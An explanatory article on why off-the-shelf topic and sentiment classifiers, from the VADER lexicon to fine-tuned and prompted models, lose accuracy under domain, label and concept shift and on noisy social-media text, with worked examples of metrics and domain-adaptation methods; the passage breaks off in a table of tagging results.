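# Why topic identification and sentiment analysis lose accuracy on unconstrained text

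## The tools and the texts they were built on

Topic identification and sentiment analysis are standard tasks in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. A topic identification program identifies what a text is about. Given "The central bank left interest rates unchanged on Thursday" and a choice of four news subjects, it should return "business". A sentiment analysis program identifies the attitude in a text, in the simplest case as positive, negative or neutral. It should classify "The food here is good" as positive. Companies run such programs on customer reviews, social scientists on speeches and tweets, and medical librarians on journal articles, usually because there is far too much text for anyone to read.

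Most of these users take a tool off the shelf instead of building their own. An off-the-shelf tool here means a word list, trained model or online service that they apply to new text without adjusting it. The new text is often unconstrained, meaning that nobody has fixed its subject, genre, author, language variety or date in advance. A week of posts from a public forum is unconstrained, unlike a folder of newspaper sports reports. A tool that does very well on news stories, biomedical abstracts or product reviews can do much worse on the forum posts. What each kind of tool takes from the text it was built on explains much of this drop.

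### Word lists and rules

The oldest tools use a lexicon, or dictionary, which is a list of words with fixed scores. For topic identification, the lexicon can be as simple as a set of keywords for each subject. For sentiment, the General Inquirer, in development since 1966, marks 1,915 words as positive and 2,291 as negative. Hutto and Gilbert (2014), in *VADER*, criticize such lists for omitting the emoticons and slang of social media and for ignoring intensity, so that "exceptional" counts for no more than "okay".

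To build VADER, Hutto and Gilbert combined words from older lists with emoticons, acronyms such as "LOL" and slang such as "meh", which gave over 9,000 candidates. Ten paid raters scored each candidate without context, from −4 to +4. Hutto and Gilbert kept the roughly 7,500 entries whose average score was not zero and whose scores had a standard deviation under 2.5. "Okay" scored 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. To develop the rules, two experts read 800 strongly positive or negative tweets and identified five cues that change how a sentiment comes across: exclamation marks, capital letters, degree words such as "extremely", the word "but", and negation. Thirty raters then scored altered copies of the same tweets, and several of VADER's adjustments are averages from those ratings. A degree word, for example, adds 0.293 points.

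The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, set out the steps for the version in the Natural Language Toolkit, a free Python library. Take "The food here is not good". Only one word has an entry, "good", at 1.9. The program checks the three words before it against a list of negations, and because "not" is on that list it multiplies the score by −0.74, which gives −1.406. It then adds up the scores of all the words (here there is just the one) and squeezes the total x into the range from −1 to 1 with the formula x/√(x² + 15):

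−1.406 / √(1.977 + 15) = −0.34

Without the "not", the result is 1.9 / √(3.61 + 15) = 0.44. VADER reverses and shrinks the score of a negated word, on the assumption that "not good" is milder than "bad".

Turning the number into a label requires choosing cut-offs. Hutto and Gilbert count anything above 0.05 as positive and anything below −0.05 as negative, which labels the two sentences correctly. But vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, a page of the tool's documentation, gives 0.5 and −0.5 as the typical cut-offs, which would make both sentences neutral. Two people can therefore use the same tool correctly on the same text and report different results.

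The three-word window also misses some negations. Hutto and Gilbert estimate that it catches nearly 90% of the negations that flip a text's polarity (its positive or negative direction), and they illustrate the rule with "The food here isn't really all that great". But the three words before "great" in that sentence are "really all that", so "isn't" falls one word outside the window. A step-by-step trace of the toolkit's code shows that it misses the negation, treats "really" as a booster, raises "great" from 3.1 to 3.36 and gives the sentence a score of 0.66, which is clearly positive. This error comes from the tool rather than from an unfamiliar kind of text, and a fair account of how a new kind of text affects accuracy has to separate out such errors.

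Öhman (2021), in *The Validity of Lexicon-based Emotion Analysis in Interdisciplinary Research*, argues that even the best emotion lexicon only counts words, and that researchers should describe its output as the distribution of emotion-laden words. Öhman still defends the method for long documents, where the overall proportions are what matter. One example is a study of nearly 1,000 Finnish party manifestos, averaging around 20,000 words or word pieces each. Even there, the researchers first adapted the lexicon to Finnish and to political language. Öhman advises using general-purpose lexicons without adaptation only on formal texts from a single domain, which excludes most of the texts people want to analyze.

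### Trained classifiers and prompted models

Later tools learn from texts that people have labelled. An algorithm finds which features of the texts go with which label. In the simplest version the features are word counts, a representation called a bag of words because it ignores word order. The usual choice now is a fine-tuned classifier. Developers first train a neural network such as BERT or RoBERTa to fill in hidden words in a huge body of general text. They then add a small output layer that gives a probability for each label, and train the network further on labelled examples of the specific task. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) describes this second step.

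A classifier trained on a collection of texts takes its labels and the boundaries between them from that collection. It also learns any regularity that happens to separate the classes there. If all the business stories in the training set date from one decade, for example, it treats the names of that decade's big companies as evidence for "business".

The newest kind of tool is the prompted model, a large language model trained to continue text and then to follow instructions. It receives the task as a written request together with the text. The prompt may include no worked examples (zero-shot) or a few (few-shot). Proboszcz and Cichosz point out that the user then needs hardly any labelled data, but the labels must be clear from their names or from a criterion someone can write down. The prompt is the model's only information about the user's collection. The model learned the boundary between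 topics such as "business" and "technology" from general text, and the people who labelled a particular test set may have drawn it elsewhere.

Older kinds of tool remain in use partly because they are cheap. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) estimated that sorting a million news items costs about $6 to $10 with fine-tuned classifiers and $276 to $1,272 with prompted models. Fine-tuned classifiers are also faster. In tests on parliamentary speeches reported in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), one took 0.02 seconds per text, while GPT-5 took 5.5 seconds.

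### Measuring how often a tool is right

All the scores that follow rest on a comparison between a tool's labels and labels from people. Suppose a person and a tool each label the same 100 forum posts, with these (invented) results:

| | Tool: positive | Tool: neutral | Tool: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: positive | 14 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| Person: neutral | 5 | 63 | 2 | 70 |
| Person: negative | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
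| Total | 20 | 75 | 5 | 100 |

The tool labels 14 + 63 + 3 = 80 of the 100 posts correctly, so its accuracy is 80%, but this figure doesn't show how well it handles negative posts. Precision is the share of the tool's "negative" labels that are right, 3 out of 5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the truly negative posts that the tool caught, 3 out of 10, or 0.30. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower value and here is 0.40. The same calculation gives 0.70 for the positive class and 0.87 for the neutral one. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.66. It weights every class equally, however rare, so a tool cannot score high by doing well only on neutral posts.

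Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement after a correction for chance. It equals 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). Observed disagreement here is 0.20. Two labels drawn at random from the pooled 200 (40 positive, 145 neutral and 15 negative) would differ about 43% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.43, or roughly 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level of chance. The correction matters most when one label dominates. A tool that called every post neutral would have an accuracy of 70% on this set, but a macro-F1 of 0.27 and an alpha of −0.13.

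Researchers also use alpha to check whether annotators agree, since a tool can hardly match a standard that the people who set it cannot apply consistently. Öhman says raw agreement is typically around 70%, and sometimes much lower.

### Why news and abstracts are favourable

News stories and biomedical abstracts have become standard test material for topic tools, and they suit the tools unusually well. Editors have checked them, so spelling is regular, sentences are complete, and words mostly appear in the same form as in the training texts. Each item usually has one subject, which appears early, often in the title. The labels are also stable. A newspaper's sections change little from year to year, and LitCovid, a collection of research articles on COVID-19, uses seven topics, including treatment, diagnosis and transmission, though an article may have more than one.

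Labelled news and research articles are also plentiful, and much of the labelling exists because editors and librarians needed it for their own work. AG News, a widely used dataset, has 120,000 training items in four classes (world, sport, business, and science and technology). LitCovid had passed 370,000 articles by the time of *Is metadata of articles about COVID-19 enough for multilabel topic classification task?*. Forums, chat logs and boxes of letters normally have nothing comparable.

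Even so, biomedical language is not simple. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, mention 763 terms for long COVID and an abbreviation, AP2, that can stand for a gene, a chemical or a cell line. A classifier trained on enough labelled abstracts can handle a difficult vocabulary, provided that the texts it is later used on have much the same vocabulary.

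Sentiment analysis tools were built on reviews, in which the writer sets out to judge one product or film. Edited news suits topic identification but not sentiment analysis, and sentiment tools do especially badly on economic news.

### Current scores, and where the test items come from

The table gives macro-F1 on two topic datasets and one set of film reviews. The AG News and IMDB figures are from February 2026. Chen and colleagues published their figures in April 2025 and took the result for BioBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, from earlier work. The newest figures, from November 2026, are in *Quantized large language models in biomedical natural language processing*, for which Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models that a hospital could run on its own machines. The Claude and GPT scores are zero-shot.

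| Test set | Fine-tuned classifier | Prompted model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 news topics | RoBERTa 0.946 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.914; GPT-4o 0.879 | Valdes Gonzalez |
| LitCovid, 7 topics | BioBERT 0.892 | GPT-4 0.588 | Chen and colleagues |
| LitCovid, 7 topics | not tested | Qwen2.5-72B 0.546; Llama-3.3-70B 0.481 | Zhan and colleagues |
| IMDB, positive or negative film reviews | RoBERTa 0.948 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.965; GPT-4o 0.961 | Valdes Gonzalez |

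Fine-tuned classifiers beat prompted models on topics, narrowly for news and by a wide margin for LitCovid, but prompted models are slightly ahead on film reviews. Valdes Gonzalez attributes the gap on AG News to a systematic mismatch between prompting and the fixed boundaries of the four topics. This seems plausible and would help explain the gap on LitCovid too. Whether an article belongs under "mechanism" depends on a curator's rule, and no prompted model has been trained on thousands of examples of that rule, whereas most readers share a rough idea of what a favourable film review is. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt does not always help, however, and it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on AG News from 0.914 to 0.906. Formatting errors may also explain some of the shortfall on LitCovid, since Zhan and colleagues found that 11.3% of outputs across their eight datasets were invalid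 even before they compressed the models. None of these prompted models is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

High scores also depend on having clear categories. Proboszcz and Cichosz tested how well tools could decide which articles belonged in each of 15 systematic reviews of drug classes. The texts were again edited biomedical writing with expert labels, but the candidates for each review covered much the same subject, few qualified, and the line between in and out was vague. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall, with 1 as the best possible value. Fine-tuned classifiers averaged 0.5, prompted models scored just above 0.4 without examples and nearly 0.5 with them, and a well-tuned older method using word counts reached 0.55.

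The high scores for fine-tuned classifiers were all measured on test items from the same source as the training items. The usual procedure is to shuffle one collection, train on most of it and test on the remainder. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, explain that the result is an unbiased estimate of later performance only if later texts come from the same distribution. They describe an early handwriting recognition competition run by NIST, the American standards institute. The training samples came from Census workers and the official test samples from high-school students. Systems with under 1% error on held-out samples from the Census workers did substantially worse on the students' samples.

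VADER uses a lexicon and needs no training set, but its best-known result also comes from text similar to the text it was built on. Hutto and Gilbert report an F1 of 0.96 on tweets, against 0.84 for individual human raters. Most of the test tweets came from the same public Twitter timeline as the tweets used to develop VADER's rules, and 200 of the 4,200 were artificial variants written to test those rules. The result is good evidence of VADER's accuracy on tweets from the early 2010s, but weak evidence of its accuracy on any other text.

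Zhou, Lokker and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Benchmarking Transformer Models for Multiclass Classification of Clinical Research Papers*, show that a fairly small change in the texts can lower a classifier's score. They trained classifiers to sort medical titles and abstracts by type of publication (original study, review, guideline or other) rather than by topic, using a dataset of 162,380 with a random tenth held back for testing. Macro-F1 on that tenth was about 0.91. The classifiers did worse on an older collection from the same university unit, labelled by nearly the same criteria. Those texts were also medical abstracts, but the papers dated from around 2000, and 40% of them belonged to the "other" class, compared with 9% in the training data. The older collection also contained no guidelines, one of the two classes that were hardest to classify. Leaving out a hard class would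 normally raise the average score, so the drop probably understates the loss from this fairly mild distribution shift (any difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on).

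## What a domain is, and how a change of domain produces errors

Zhou and colleagues' classifiers did worse on older medical abstracts, even though these came from the same field, genre and university unit as the training texts. Whether the older abstracts count as a different domain depends on the definition of "domain", which researchers disagree about. The disagreement matters in practice because the definition a user adopts affects which differences between two collections they look out for.

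### A disputed word

*Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning* (Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira, 2006) emphasizes differences in vocabulary between domains. Its example is a program that learns grammar from the Wall Street Journal and is then used on biomedical abstracts full of words like "oncogenic". *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (Plank, 2016) contrasts this with McClosky's broader view, in which a domain is the style, genre and medium of a document. Plank adds that writers often use "domain", "genre", "register", "style" and "text type" interchangeably.

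The two views can lead to different expectations. A newspaper columnist's complaint about bank charges and a customer's tweet about them share much of their vocabulary but differ in style, genre and medium. Someone who thinks of domains as vocabularies would expect a sentiment tool built on such columns to do fairly well on such tweets, but someone who shares McClosky's view would not.

Researchers mostly treat each dataset as a domain, but this is a rough approximation, as Ramponi and Plank (2020) show in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*. The Wall Street Journal sentences in the Penn Treebank, a collection with hand-made grammatical analyses, have been used almost everywhere as the standard sample of news, yet they include reviews and some prose. Ramponi and Plank also ask whether Twitter is one domain or many, and in a tagging experiment by Plank, the same programs did far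 worse on one sample of tweets than on another. Texts also differ in ways that the usual labels don't capture. Plank cites a finding that imperatives are about a hundred times as common in a collection of web text as in newswire, a difference that a comparison by subject could easily miss.

### Variety space

Plank's proposal is to stop looking for sharp categories and to think of every text as a point in a "variety space". The formula is

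D ~ P(X, Y | V)

where D is a dataset, X stands for the texts and Y for their labels. The sign ~ means "is a random sample from", and the bar means "given". V stands for a set of hidden factors, including language or dialect, topic, genre, and the age, gender and personality of the writer. So the formula treats a dataset as a sample of labelled texts, and the chance of drawing any particular text with any particular label depends on V. A domain is then a region of the space with typical members near the middle and no exact edge. Plank takes this idea of graded membership from Wittgenstein and from prototype theory in cognitive science.

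Suppose someone trains a classifier on restaurant reviews written by middle-aged Americans in 2015, then applies it to restaurant reviews written by British teenagers in 2025. The subject and genre are the same, but the texts differ in at least three other dimensions (the writers' age, their dialect and the date). The formula also allows V to affect the labels. Ramponi and Plank include annotators' biases among the hidden factors, so two teams can produce different datasets from the same posts by labelling them differently.

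The formula's weakness is that, as Plank concedes, nobody knows how many factors V contains or what types they are. Without a list of them, no one can calculate how far apart two collections are or confirm that they match. After a tool fails, someone can always name a factor that differed, but the formula can't be used to identify that factor beforehand. It is more useful as a warning than as a theory, and the warning is serious for unconstrained text, where most of the factors are free to vary and a score on one week's forum posts may not hold for the next week's.

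A domain here means a set of texts that share features people can usually check, such as subject, genre, medium, authors and period.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

A more tractable approach ignores what caused a difference and asks which probabilities changed. P(X) describes how common each possible text is, P(Y) how common each label is, and P(Y|X) how likely a given text is to deserve a given label. The joint probability of a text and its label factors in two ways:

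P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. The mix of texts changes, but any given text would get the same label in either collection. *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from sentiment analysis. The phrase "energy efficient" does not appear in the book reviews used to train a classifier, so the classifier gives it a weight of zero and misses obvious praise in a fridge review. Similarly, a topic classifier trained on a newspaper's business pages might receive the forum post "rates up again, there goes my mortgage". The label should still be "business", but the post contains little of the wording the classifier learned from.

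In label shift, the class proportions P(Y) change, but the distribution of texts within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) lists the share of negative reviews in 22 categories of Amazon products, which ranges from 8% for music to 38% for software. A topic classifier faces label shift if it was trained on equal numbers of stories about business and three other news topics, then applied to a forum where only one post in fifty is about business.

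In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same text should get a different label. For example, "completely unpredictable" is praise for a thriller but criticism of a car's brakes. In topic identification, one newspaper may file a phone maker's quarterly results under business and another under technology. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) also counts the arrival of new classes as concept shift, as when a program that can choose from only four news topics receives a post about gardening.

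A move from film reviews to a public forum usually involves all of these at once. Whether a change counts as covariate or concept shift also depends on the tool's input. If a program only counts opinion words, the thriller and the brakes give it the same X with opposite labels. If the input is the whole review, including the word "brakes", the two texts differ and no label has to change. A fine-tuned classifier or a prompted model can therefore sometimes handle cases that a word list cannot, because the text is only unfamiliar to it.

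Formal definitions of a domain differ on whether concept shift is a change of domain. Ramponi and Plank define a domain by the texts and P(X) alone, and assign P(Y|X) to the task. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) defines a domain as a distribution of texts together with a rule for labelling them. Under this second definition, two newspapers that print identical stories but file them by different rules are two domains.

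### Label shift in numbers

Label shift is easy to overlook because a tool's results can become much less reliable even when it handles each kind of text as well as before. For example, a tool might correctly identify 80% of negative texts (a recall of 0.80) and wrongly label 10% of the other texts as negative (a false-positive rate of 0.10). Its user runs it on two sets of 1,000 texts.

| | 500 texts are negative | 100 texts are negative |
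|---|---|---|
| Negative texts it labels negative | 400 | 80 |
| Other texts it labels negative | 50 | 90 |
| Precision | 400/450 = 89% | 80/170 = 47% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89% |
| Share of all texts it labels negative | 45% | 17% |

In the second set, more than half of the texts the tool labels negative are not negative. The tool distinguishes the two kinds as well as before, but the second set has many more non-negative texts for it to mislabel. Accuracy still rises from 85% to 89%, so a user who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the tool was doing better on the new texts.

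The last row matters to anyone who uses such a tool to estimate public mood. The tool slightly underestimates the share of negative posts when they are common (45% instead of 50%) and greatly overestimates it when they are rare (17% instead of 10%). A real fall in negative posts from 50% to 10% would look like a fall from 45% to 17%.

Differences of this size occur in ordinary data. With the shares that Glorot and colleagues list, the same tool would have a precision of 83% on software reviews and 42% on music reviews. This assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay fixed, as they do under pure label shift. When the texts also change, both rates usually change.

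### A limit on the error in a new domain

Ben-David and colleagues asked how badly a classifier can do in a new domain, the "target", when its error in the old domain, the "source", is known. They considered tasks with two labels, such as positive and negative. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their answer is

target error ≤ source error + ½ divergence + λ

The source error is the share of source texts that the classifier gets wrong, which an ordinary in-domain test estimates.

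The divergence compares the texts of the two domains and needs no labels. Two classifiers of the same type, for example two ways of weighting the same 1,600 words, may disagree more often on texts from one domain than on texts from the other. The divergence is twice the largest gap between the two disagreement rates that any pair of such classifiers can produce. If it is zero, classifiers of that type cannot distinguish the two collections.

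λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier of that type could achieve if it were chosen using the correct labels for both domains. A large λ means that no single classifier of that type suits both domains, so learning from the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for the target.

The proof takes three steps. Call the trained classifier h and the best joint classifier h*.

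1. Whenever h mislabels a target text, either h* mislabels it too or the two disagree about it. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target texts.
2. By the definition of divergence, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on source texts plus half the divergence.
3. On source texts, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement there is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

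The target error is therefore at most the source error of h, plus half the divergence, plus λ, the sum of the two errors of h*. For example, if the source error is 0.10, half the divergence is 0.15 and λ is 0.05, the target error is at most 0.30.

Words that change polarity between domains increase λ. Suppose "unpredictable" is the only opinion word in a fifth of film reviews and a fifth of car reviews, and that it is praise for a film but a complaint about a car. A classifier that uses only opinion words and gives each one a fixed weight will mislabel 20% of the texts in one of the two domains, whichever sign it gives "unpredictable", so λ is at least 0.20. The divergence may still be zero, because the same opinion words can be equally common in both collections. A classifier trained on the film reviews could then make no errors on them but mislabel 20% of the car reviews, and no comparison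 of unlabelled texts would reveal the problem.

For product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues treat λ as negligible. They argue that a good universal classifier probably exists, one that gives high positive weights to all positive words and high negative weights to all negative words, whatever the product. This assumption is reasonable for reviews on one shopping site, where most opinion words keep their direction, but much less safe for a forum with many subjects and groups of users. Checking it means estimating λ, which requires labelled target texts. As Ben-David and colleagues note, someone with enough of them would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere.

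The bound is only an upper limit on a tool's error rate, and the true rate may be far below it. The limit can also be too high to be useful. The full version has an extra term for the risk that the unlabelled samples are unrepresentative, and this term grows with the number of word weights a classifier can adjust. With 1,600 features and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per domain, roughly the setting of Ben-David and colleagues' experiments, the term alone is about 9, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. They say they had far too little data for meaningful numbers and used the theory to study how the quantities are related. The bound also does not show which texts a tool will get wrong, or in which direction.

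### The product-review experiments

*Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007) reports the founding experiment on sentiment across domains, and much of the later work uses its data. The data are Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative labelled reviews of each. Training on one type of product and testing on another gives twelve possible transfers. Every set is half positive and half negative, so the experiment excludes label shift. The site, genre and medium also stay the same, so the change of domain is milder than a move to unconstrained text.

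*Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Ziser and Reichart, 2016) repeats all twelve transfers and adds a harder one, to sentences from social media blogs. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy of a plain classifier that uses single words and word pairs, then its accuracy after structural correspondence learning, the method that Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira adapted to sentiment. Guessing would score 50% on the product reviews.

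| Trained on | Books | DVDs | Electronics | Kitchen | Blog sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | – | 76.0 → 78.8 | 70.0 → 71.9 | 74.0 → 77.2 | 62.7 → 68.7 |
| DVDs | 73.6 → 73.2 | – | 70.9 → 71.5 | 73.2 → 74.0 | 74.7 → 76.7 |
| Electronics | 67.9 → 68.5 | 69.2 → 70.4 | – | 82.4 → 82.9 | 62.0 → 66.2 |
| Kitchen | 67.7 → 69.3 | 70.2 → 72.2 | 81.6 → 82.2 | – | 61.6 → 70.4 |

Without adaptation, accuracy averages 78% for transfers within two pairs of products, books and DVDs or electronics and kitchen appliances, and 70% for the other eight product transfers. Results on blogs are more erratic. The plain classifier trained on kitchen reviews gets 81.6% on electronics but 61.6% on blog sentences, while the one trained on DVD reviews gets 74.7% on blog sentences, which is higher than its accuracy on books, electronics or kitchen appliances.

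Some products are easier to classify than others, so these accuracies alone don't show how much accuracy is lost by changing domain. Glorot and colleagues define the transfer loss as the error of a classifier trained on another domain minus the error of a plain classifier trained on the target domain. *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* reports a difference of up to 10 percentage points on a larger set of reviews of the same four products.

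 The test in *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* (2015) covered every pairing of the four products and 27,677 reviews.

The table gives a rough minimum for each loss if we assume that a classifier trained on the target product would do at least as well as one trained on the most similar other product. For kitchen reviews, the best other product to train on is electronics, which gives 82.4% accuracy. Training on books lowers accuracy by at least 8.4 points, and training on DVDs by at least 9.2. For electronics reviews, the minimum losses are 11.6 points from books and 10.7 from DVDs. For book and DVD reviews, the minimum losses are between 5.7 and 6.8 points. Even if the four transfers between similar products are counted as zero loss, the average loss across all transfers is over 5 points.

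All these classifiers used the counts or presence of words and word pairs, and a word missing from the training reviews had no influence on the result. Networks pretrained on general text have processed "energy efficient" many times before they are trained on labelled reviews, so the figures in the table do not apply to them.

### Structural correspondence learning

Structural correspondence learning addresses the problem of missing words. Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira invented it for tagging parts of speech. It needs labelled texts only from the source domain, but many unlabelled texts from both domains. For a transfer from DVDs to kitchen appliances, it works as follows.

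1. Choose several hundred "pivots", words or word pairs that are frequent in both domains and informative about sentiment, such as "excellent" and "terrible". The 2007 version picks the frequent words with the highest mutual information with the source labels, meaning those whose presence or absence reveals most about whether a DVD review is positive.
2. For each pivot, train a small linear classifier to predict from the other words in a review whether the pivot occurs in it. The reviews themselves contain the answers, so nobody has to label anything. "Thrilling" in a DVD review and "sturdy" in a kitchen review will both tend to raise the predicted chance of "excellent".
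3. Put the weights of all these classifiers side by side in a matrix and compress it by singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the few directions that account for most of the variation. Words that predict the same pivots, such as "thrilling" and "sturdy", end up close together.
4. Use the compressed matrix to calculate some extra features for every review, and add them to the original word features. Train the sentiment classifier on the labelled DVD reviews and apply it to the kitchen reviews.

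The classifier learns from "thrilling" that a high value of an extra feature indicates praise. "Sturdy" also raises that feature's value, so the classifier can recognise it as praise even if no labelled review contained the word.

Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira report that their version removed an average of 46% of the error due to the change of domain, compared with a plain classifier, and 30% compared with the original method. Ziser and Reichart found smaller gains in their replication. Average accuracy over the twelve product transfers rose from 73.1% to 74.3%, which is less than a quarter of the minimum average loss estimated above. Accuracy on the transfer from DVDs to books fell slightly. Ziser and Reichart used unlabelled reviews that were mostly positive, as real reviews are, whereas the 2007 experiment used balanced ones. They also tested on all 2,000 labelled reviews of each product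 instead of 400. The method helped more on blog sentences, where average accuracy rose from 65.2% to 70.5%.

Structural correspondence learning cannot correct a change of polarity. It assumes that pivots behave the same way in both domains but checks their link with sentiment only in the source. If "unpredictable" were common in both film and car reviews and a good sign of praise for films, the method could choose it as a pivot and spread the mistake to related words. The method also requires a sample of the target domain in advance. Plank criticises domain adaptation in general for assuming that such a sample is available. This assumption is a problem for unconstrained text because next month's posts may come from a part of the variety space that nobody has sampled.

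### Measuring the distance between domains

Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira also found a measure of similarity between domains that correlated well with how well a classifier transferred. They suggested using it to choose a few domains to label whose classifiers would serve many others. The usual measure of this kind is a practical stand-in for the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. A user mixes unlabelled texts from two domains, trains a classifier to tell which domain each text came from, and measures its error ε on held-out texts. Glorot and colleagues give the formula as

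distance = 2(1 − 2ε)

If the classifier can only guess, its error ε is 0.5 and the distance is 0. If it is always right, the distance is 2. An error of 10% gives a distance of 1.6. Ben-David and colleagues tried the measure with clothing reviews as the target and found that training on reviews of more distant products led to more errors.

Glorot and colleagues trained a neural network on unlabelled reviews to produce new features, which reduced the average error over the twelve transfers from 24.3% to 16.7%. This was puzzling because the new features also made the domains easier to tell apart, which increased the measured distance between them. When the researchers looked at which features each task relied on, they found that the network had largely separated the features that identify the product from those that express an opinion. A sentiment classifier could therefore ignore the product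 features, however much they differed between domains.

This is consistent with the bound, which only sets an upper limit, but it makes the distance hard to use as a forecast. Two collections can be easy to tell apart because of words that are irrelevant to the task. They can also be nearly indistinguishable and still need different labels, as in the example of "unpredictable". The measure is most useful for ranking candidate training sets for the same type of classifier, when there is reason to think the labels mean the same thing in all of them.

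### Shortcut features

A classifier can also do well in its own domain by relying on shortcut features, which separate the classes in a particular collection but are not part of what the labels mean. The company names in the earlier example of business stories from a single decade are shortcuts. Tamang and colleagues describe how models trained to minimise errors on a training set often pick up such features and miss more stable ones. Because training counts only errors, it favours a coincidental feature as much as a genuine sign of sentiment if both reduce the count equally.

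An ordinary test does not expose the problem, as an invented example shows. A manufacturer sells a faulty toaster, and 90% of the reviews that mention the brand are negative. A classifier that treats the brand name as a sign of a negative review will label 90% of those reviews correctly. If its developers shuffle the collection and hold back a tenth for testing, about 90% of the test reviews that mention the brand will also be negative, and the score will look good. Then the manufacturer fixes the fault, and only 20% of the new reviews that mention the brand are negative. The classifier still labels all of them negative, so it labels only 20% correctly.

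The divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound captures this kind of risk. The brand-name classifier and one that uses the opinion words correctly disagree on 10% of the old reviews that mention the brand and 80% of the new ones. The old test set contains too few disagreements to show clearly which classifier has learned to recognise sentiment.

A high score therefore doesn't show whether a tool has learned the task or a shortcut. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023) warn in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* that the accuracy of language-processing models may be inflated because the models are sensitive to systematic biases in the data. A larger random test set from the same collection would contain the same coincidences, so it would only measure the inflated score more precisely. Testing the tool on reviews kept out of training, such as every review of one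 brand or every review after a certain date, can reveal the shortcut before the tool goes into use.

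## Spelling, dialect, mixed languages and change over time

Product reviews on one shopping site differ from each other mainly in vocabulary. Forum posts and tweets also depart from edited prose in spelling, punctuation and grammar, and sometimes switch languages partway through. These departures can cause errors before a program starts to identify a text's topic or sentiment. *What to do about bad language on the internet* (Eisenstein, 2013) quotes tweets by celebrities, including one by the comedian Sarah Silverman: "Boom! Ya ur website suxx bro".

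### One post in a processing chain

Many older tools pass a text through a chain of programs, each working on the previous one's output. They could make errors on Silverman's post at almost every step.

1. Language identification. A program estimates the probability that the text is English, and the user discards texts below some threshold. The post has only six words. "Ur" and "suxx" are not standard English spellings, and "ya" is also a common Spanish word, so the estimate may be low.
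2. Splitting into tokens, here words and punctuation marks. This post is easy to split because it has ordinary spaces. Another of Eisenstein's examples has a full stop after almost every word ("great. job. and."), which a program could mistake for a series of one-word sentences.
3. Tagging. A part-of-speech tagger marks each word as a noun, verb and so on. If it has no record of "suxx", it has to guess from the spelling and the neighbouring words, and it may choose "noun". "Ur" is ambiguous too, since it can stand for "your" or "you're".
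4. Classification. Suppose the sentiment program uses a lexicon that lists "suck" as a negative verb. It finds no entry for a noun spelled "suxx", adds up a total of zero and labels an obvious insult neutral.

Later programs usually can't repair an earlier mistake. If the language filter discards the post, even a perfect sentiment classifier never receives it.

This can happen to a whole group of writers. In *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) collected Google reviews and Reddit comments from Australia, India and Britain. They kept only reviews that a language identifier rated at least 98% likely to be English. The same identifier gave the Australian and British Reddit comments an average probability of 98% but the Indian ones only 87%, probably because some of them mix English with another language. An average that low means that at least 11% of the Indian comments scored below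 98%. Applying this filter to forum posts would remove those comments, and the accuracy score on the remaining ones would not show the loss.

The number of posts damaged depends on whether the programs' errors fall on the same posts. Suppose each of four programs makes an irreparable error on 5% of posts. If the errors are independent, 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of posts have no errors. If all four programs fail on the same posts, 95% have none. Unusual spelling tends to make programs fail on the same posts, so the average loss is small but some people's posts are repeatedly misanalyzed.

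Early programs lost a lot of accuracy on tweets. Eisenstein cites a widely used tagger whose accuracy fell from 97% on the Wall Street Journal to 85% on Twitter, and a name-recognition program whose F1 fell from 0.86 on its usual test set to 0.44 on tweets. A topic classifier that relied on the names of companies and politicians would have missed many of those names.

### Two samples of tweets

Plank's 2016 tagging experiment shows how uneven such losses can be. Plank trained two taggers on Wall Street Journal articles and tested them without adjustment on ten sets of texts. The table gives results for the better tagger, a neural network that used whole words and their characters. A word is unknown if it does not occur in the training articles.

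| Test texts | Unknown words | Tagging accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 20% | 97.85% |
| Web answers | 27% | 91.93% |
| Emails | 29% | 92.20% |
| Tweets, first sample | 28% | 92.26% |
| Tweets, second sample | 52% | 67.16% |
| Reviews by people under 35 | 20% | 86.53% |
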